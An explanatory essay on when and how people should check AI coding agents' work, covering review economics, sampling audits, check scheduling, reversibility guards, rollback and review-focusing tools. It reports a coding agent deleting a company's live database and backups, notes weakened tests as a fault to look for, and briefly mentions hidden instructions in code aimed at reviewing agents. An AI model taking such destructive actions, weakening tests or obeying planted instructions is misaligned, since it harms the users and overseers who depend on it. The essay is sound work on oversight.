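Monperrus claims that human review of routine changes now takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, which also delays changes. But he doesn't measure the point at which review stops being worthwhile. In a fuller draft, he acknowledges that without a controlled comparison, claims that agents are better or worse reviewers "rest on proxy evidence". He also describes agent reviews as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. But in Song's experiment, three rounds of review by the same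 model found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors.

Because agents can miss defects, Monperrus suggests requiring several of them, possibly using different models, to agree before a change is merged. The shared geometry mistake in his own experiment shows the limits of this approach. Requiring unanimous approval would also block more sound changes. If three reviewers each object to 10% of sound changes, and their errors are independent, together they will block about 27%. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agents in the code, a problem Monperrus acknowledges nobody has fully solved.

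Osmani, who uses agents to sort incoming pull requests, objects that a model can't take responsibility for a failure or decide whether a change was worth making. He also thinks models rarely detect unwritten requirements. On responsibility, Monperrus replies that automatic checks already block software releases without a named person responsible for every verdict. He would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

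Monperrus's position is therefore less extreme than his title suggests. Yang and colleagues also accept review without people for small changes where a mistake would do little harm. The disagreement is mostly about ordinary changes to software that people depend on. Monperrus would let an agent approve "incremental features" alone, and partial refunds could easily count as one.

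## Where should a person spend limited checking time?

Monperrus argues for ending routine human review partly because of the effort it takes, but whether that effort is justified depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A person with limited time should usually start by settling what the software must do and checking actions that can't be undone, then review the parts of the finished code where a fault would do serious harm. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining changes can then show whether lighter checking is letting too many faults through.

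### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing if:

chance of a fault × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose that 5% of an agent's changes contain a fault, that a reviewer catches 40% of them (roughly what people managed with planted silent defects), and that each catch avoids a loss of $2,000. The average review then saves 5% × 40% × $2,000 = $40. Fifteen minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour costs $25, so the review pays. These figures are only illustrative, and the answer changes with the kind of software:

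| | Loss avoided per catch | Average saving per review | Worth $25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | $50 | $1 | No |
| Ordinary feature | $2,000 | $40 | Yes |
| Payment system | $50,000 | $1,000 | Yes, and so is a second reviewer |

Checking code now prevents only the extra harm a fault would cause if it were found later. If a developer would notice a broken prototype the next morning and ask the agent to fix it, reviewing the code today prevents very little harm.

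Human review saves less when other checks have already caught some of the faults. If an automated reviewer has removed 70% of them, 1.5% of changes are still faulty, and a human review of the ordinary feature saves only $12. The argument for ending human review is strongest for features like this. For the payment system, the same review still saves $300. Both estimates are probably somewhat too high, because people and models tend to miss the same bugs.

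Many people already follow a rough version of this rule. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry and when the AI had done well before.

Relying on past success is risky because people only count the faults they noticed. If 5% of changes contain a fault and a developer catches 40% of those faults, the developer will find faults in only 2% of changes. Using 2% in the formula gives a saving of $16, so the developer would wrongly conclude that a $25 review isn't worth doing. They would then check less and notice even fewer faults. Several interviewees didn't realise they had stopped checking until they saw something visibly wrong, such as a citation of an article that didn't exist.

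### What a clean sample can show

A team can get a better estimate of its fault rate by auditing a random sample of its changes. If 1% of changes were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). So if reviewers examine 300 changes and find no faults, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, assuming the reviewers catch every fault in the sample.

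If reviewers catch only 40% of faults, the upper bound on the share of faulty changes rises to about 2.5%, because they would then find faults in only 40% × 2.5% = 1% of changes. A team that merges 3,000 changes a month could then be merging up to about 75 faulty ones.

This calculation assumes that the team chose the changes at random, that faults occur independently and that reviewers are equally likely to catch each one. It also assumes that the agent and the work stay much the same, so the team needs a new sample when the model changes or the project is unfamiliar. A team can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting faults, although these may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

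The average fault rate can also be low when the rate in a dangerous area is high. If 3% of changes affect payments, a sample of 300 will include about nine of them. Even if perfect reviewers find no faults in those nine, the fault rate in the payment code could still be as high as 28%. The team should sample payment changes separately or review them all.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes spot checks of whether people at AI companies still understand their own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. A failed audit would halt any release that depended on the work.

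If people fail to understand 5% of the work, 14 random audits have about an even chance of finding at least one such case, while 45 have a 90% chance and 90 have a 99% chance. But if auditors recognised a lack of understanding only 40% of the time, they would need 114 audits for a 90% chance. The paper therefore recommends that when failures are rare, auditors also check work that shows warning signs. This should find more problems per audit, but only the random audits can be used to estimate how common the problems are overall.

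### Before, during or after the work

| When | What the person checks | What this can catch | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The plan and the acceptance tests, which define what finished work must do | A misread request or a poor approach | Coding mistakes, departures from the plan and cases nobody thought of |
| During | Actions that nobody can undo | A deletion, payment or message that the user didn't want | Silent defects in the code |
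| After | High-risk parts of the diff, such as code that handles money, access or personal data, and any changed tests | Wrong logic, weakened tests and unrequested changes | Faults in code that looked low-risk, or that appear only when the program runs |

Developers often intervene over problems that an earlier check might have prevented. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of respondents said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach is wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. These figures leave out defects that developers don't notice.

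People rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, but a plan can repeat an ambiguity in the request, as in the refund example. An acceptance test with two refunds on one order would have settled what the developer meant. Specifying that test might take two minutes, or about $3 of the developer's time. The test would also check the refund rule after every later change, at almost no extra cost.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when a user should check an agent's work. Every check takes the user's time, but a late check leaves more steps to search for the mistake and more work for the agent to redo. Their method finds the schedule with the lowest expected total time, given the chance that each step succeeds and the time each activity takes.

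In one study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks reduced the average time per task to 229 seconds, from 265 with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent made a mistake early in the task and 2% when it did so in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

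This supports checking early, but the schedule may not suit coding agents. The method assumes that users will recognise a mistake when they look at it, but they often don't recognise silent defects. Most of the measured time was also time the agent spent working, when a developer could do something else. Because the method only minimises time, it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

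To direct a person's checking time to actions that are hard to undo, the harness has to recognise them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 tools into five levels of reversibility and built a guard that requests approval based on those levels. In records of earlier agent runs, the guard would have stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data. It would have added only nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

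That is few enough for a person to investigate each one properly, although the test didn't measure whether people would then make the right decision. The ratings are also unsettled, because when a reviewer working with AI approved ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched the guard's.

### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

If a team can undo a mistake cheaply, catching it in advance avoids less loss, so fewer changes need a person's approval first.

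Small tasks help because a person has less work to search for errors and less to discard if they find one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, each check took 38% less time when people checked at intervals, since they only had to consider the latest steps.

A staging environment is a copy of the live system where a team can try a change before customers use it. It is a good place to find pages that crash, but the refund fault would appear there only if somebody tried two refunds on one order.

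Rollback, which returns software to an earlier version, could restore the shop's old refund code in minutes. It wouldn't recover money already paid out, so the loss depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. Suppose the fault costs $200 a day. A daily comparison of refunds with payments would limit the loss to about $200, while a month's delay would raise it to $6,000. With the earlier rates of 5% and 40%, reviewing the code in advance would save an average of $4 if the fault were caught within a day and $120 if it took a month. A daily check could therefore prevent more loss than a careful reading of the code.

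Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete them too. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same request wiped the company's backups at Railway, its cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay gives people time to notice a mistake that happened too fast to interrupt.

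The harness can also save a copy of whatever the agent is about to change. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), a system that could restore the earlier state slowed the agent's work by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. Restoring a copy can still do damage if people or programs have made other changes since. For example, returning a shop's database to yesterday's version would also erase today's orders.

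Restoring a local copy cannot recall a sent email or reverse a request to another company's system. *Parallax* (2026) therefore recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system's control, even when the harness can undo everything inside the system.

### Tools that direct attention

In their position paper on the missing role of humans in coding agent research, Wang and colleagues argue that what a person gets to check should depend on the task and the user. A data-processing program might come with a short summary of its main steps, including how it handles missing values, while a web page might come with a visual preview. They also want agents to stop at decisions that affect what happens next, instead of following one autonomy setting for everything. The paper doesn't test whether these proposals help people find faults.

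In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran a small controlled test of a similar idea. Their tool shows a map of what each part of a project does and highlights the parts the agent has changed. Sixteen developers directed a coding agent through three connected tasks, half with the map and half with only a chat window.

Afterwards, both groups took a test on the features the agent had just built for them. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, so neither group understood the work well. The map may have helped people understand how the parts fit together, and its users kept a steadier pace on the later tasks. But all eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. Everyone's code passed the supplied tests, so the study doesn't show whether the map helps people catch faulty work.

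Meta's ARCTIC system directs reviewers more explicitly. It summarises what the developer wanted, scores how far the code departs from that, and uses a tool called Spotlight to pick out risky parts of the diff. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) tested Spotlight on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. In about 10% of them, one of Spotlight's top five findings pointed to the right place, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Spotlight flagged 58% of the changes as needing any comment.

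A reviewer who read only the highlighted code would therefore miss most of these problems. Yet when Spotlight finds nothing and the code seems to match the request, the author can approve their own change without a colleague's review. Meta has traced no defects to self-approved changes, but 0.33% of them were later reverted, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The difference may be due to chance, since only 78 authors a week completed self-review.

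The score that measures how far code departs from the request looks more promising. Authors who saw it reduced the mismatch by an extra 5.76 points on a 100-point scale when they revised their code. However, they had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

Highlights can also waste attention. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), 48 of 55 pieces of early feedback on a highlighting tool were negative. Some users complained that it highlighted routine code and test files. But a tool that never highlighted test files would have missed the clearest sign of the refund fault.

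An agent can also learn when each developer wants to be asked. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks in less often for the kinds of action a developer has approved before. In a test with 11 file changes and a simulated cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four of the changes required a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others, while Claude Code with written instructions stopped for only two of the four. But real developers often approve actions by reflex, and an agent that learns from those approvals could stop asking when it should ask more.

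### Reading everything, intervening or judging results

People who insist on close reading are usually thinking of code that others will rely on and maintain for years. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 125 respondents said they now check AI-generated changes more deeply, for example by running them locally and examining business rules and edge cases. Another common demand, from 119 respondents, was for information before they start reviewing, such as a human explanation of the change or a clear owner.

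People who mainly want the power to intervene usually have in mind fast-moving projects with many agents and automated checks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". He says Anthropic is one step short of this stage and moving toward it. Intervention works if people notice trouble in time and know what to change, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in.

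Judging only the result makes most sense for prototypes, web pages and personal tools, where the user can see what matters and a mistake does little harm. It also lets people who can't read code use coding agents. Wang and colleagues note that agents now control things outside software, and reverting the code won't undo the damage if an agent unlocks a front door or turns on a stove by mistake.

These positions suit different kinds of software, so they conflict less than they seem to. A deeper disagreement is whether reading code is valuable even when the reader finds no faults. The cost-benefit rule counts only the faults a review catches, but reading also helps people understand a system well enough to intervene later. In Shukla and colleagues' survey of 21 experienced users, 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. *Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments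 in which AI use impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library.

If the same happens on long projects, skipping one review makes later ones less likely to catch a fault. The rule would then undervalue reading, especially for the few people a team relies on when something goes wrong.
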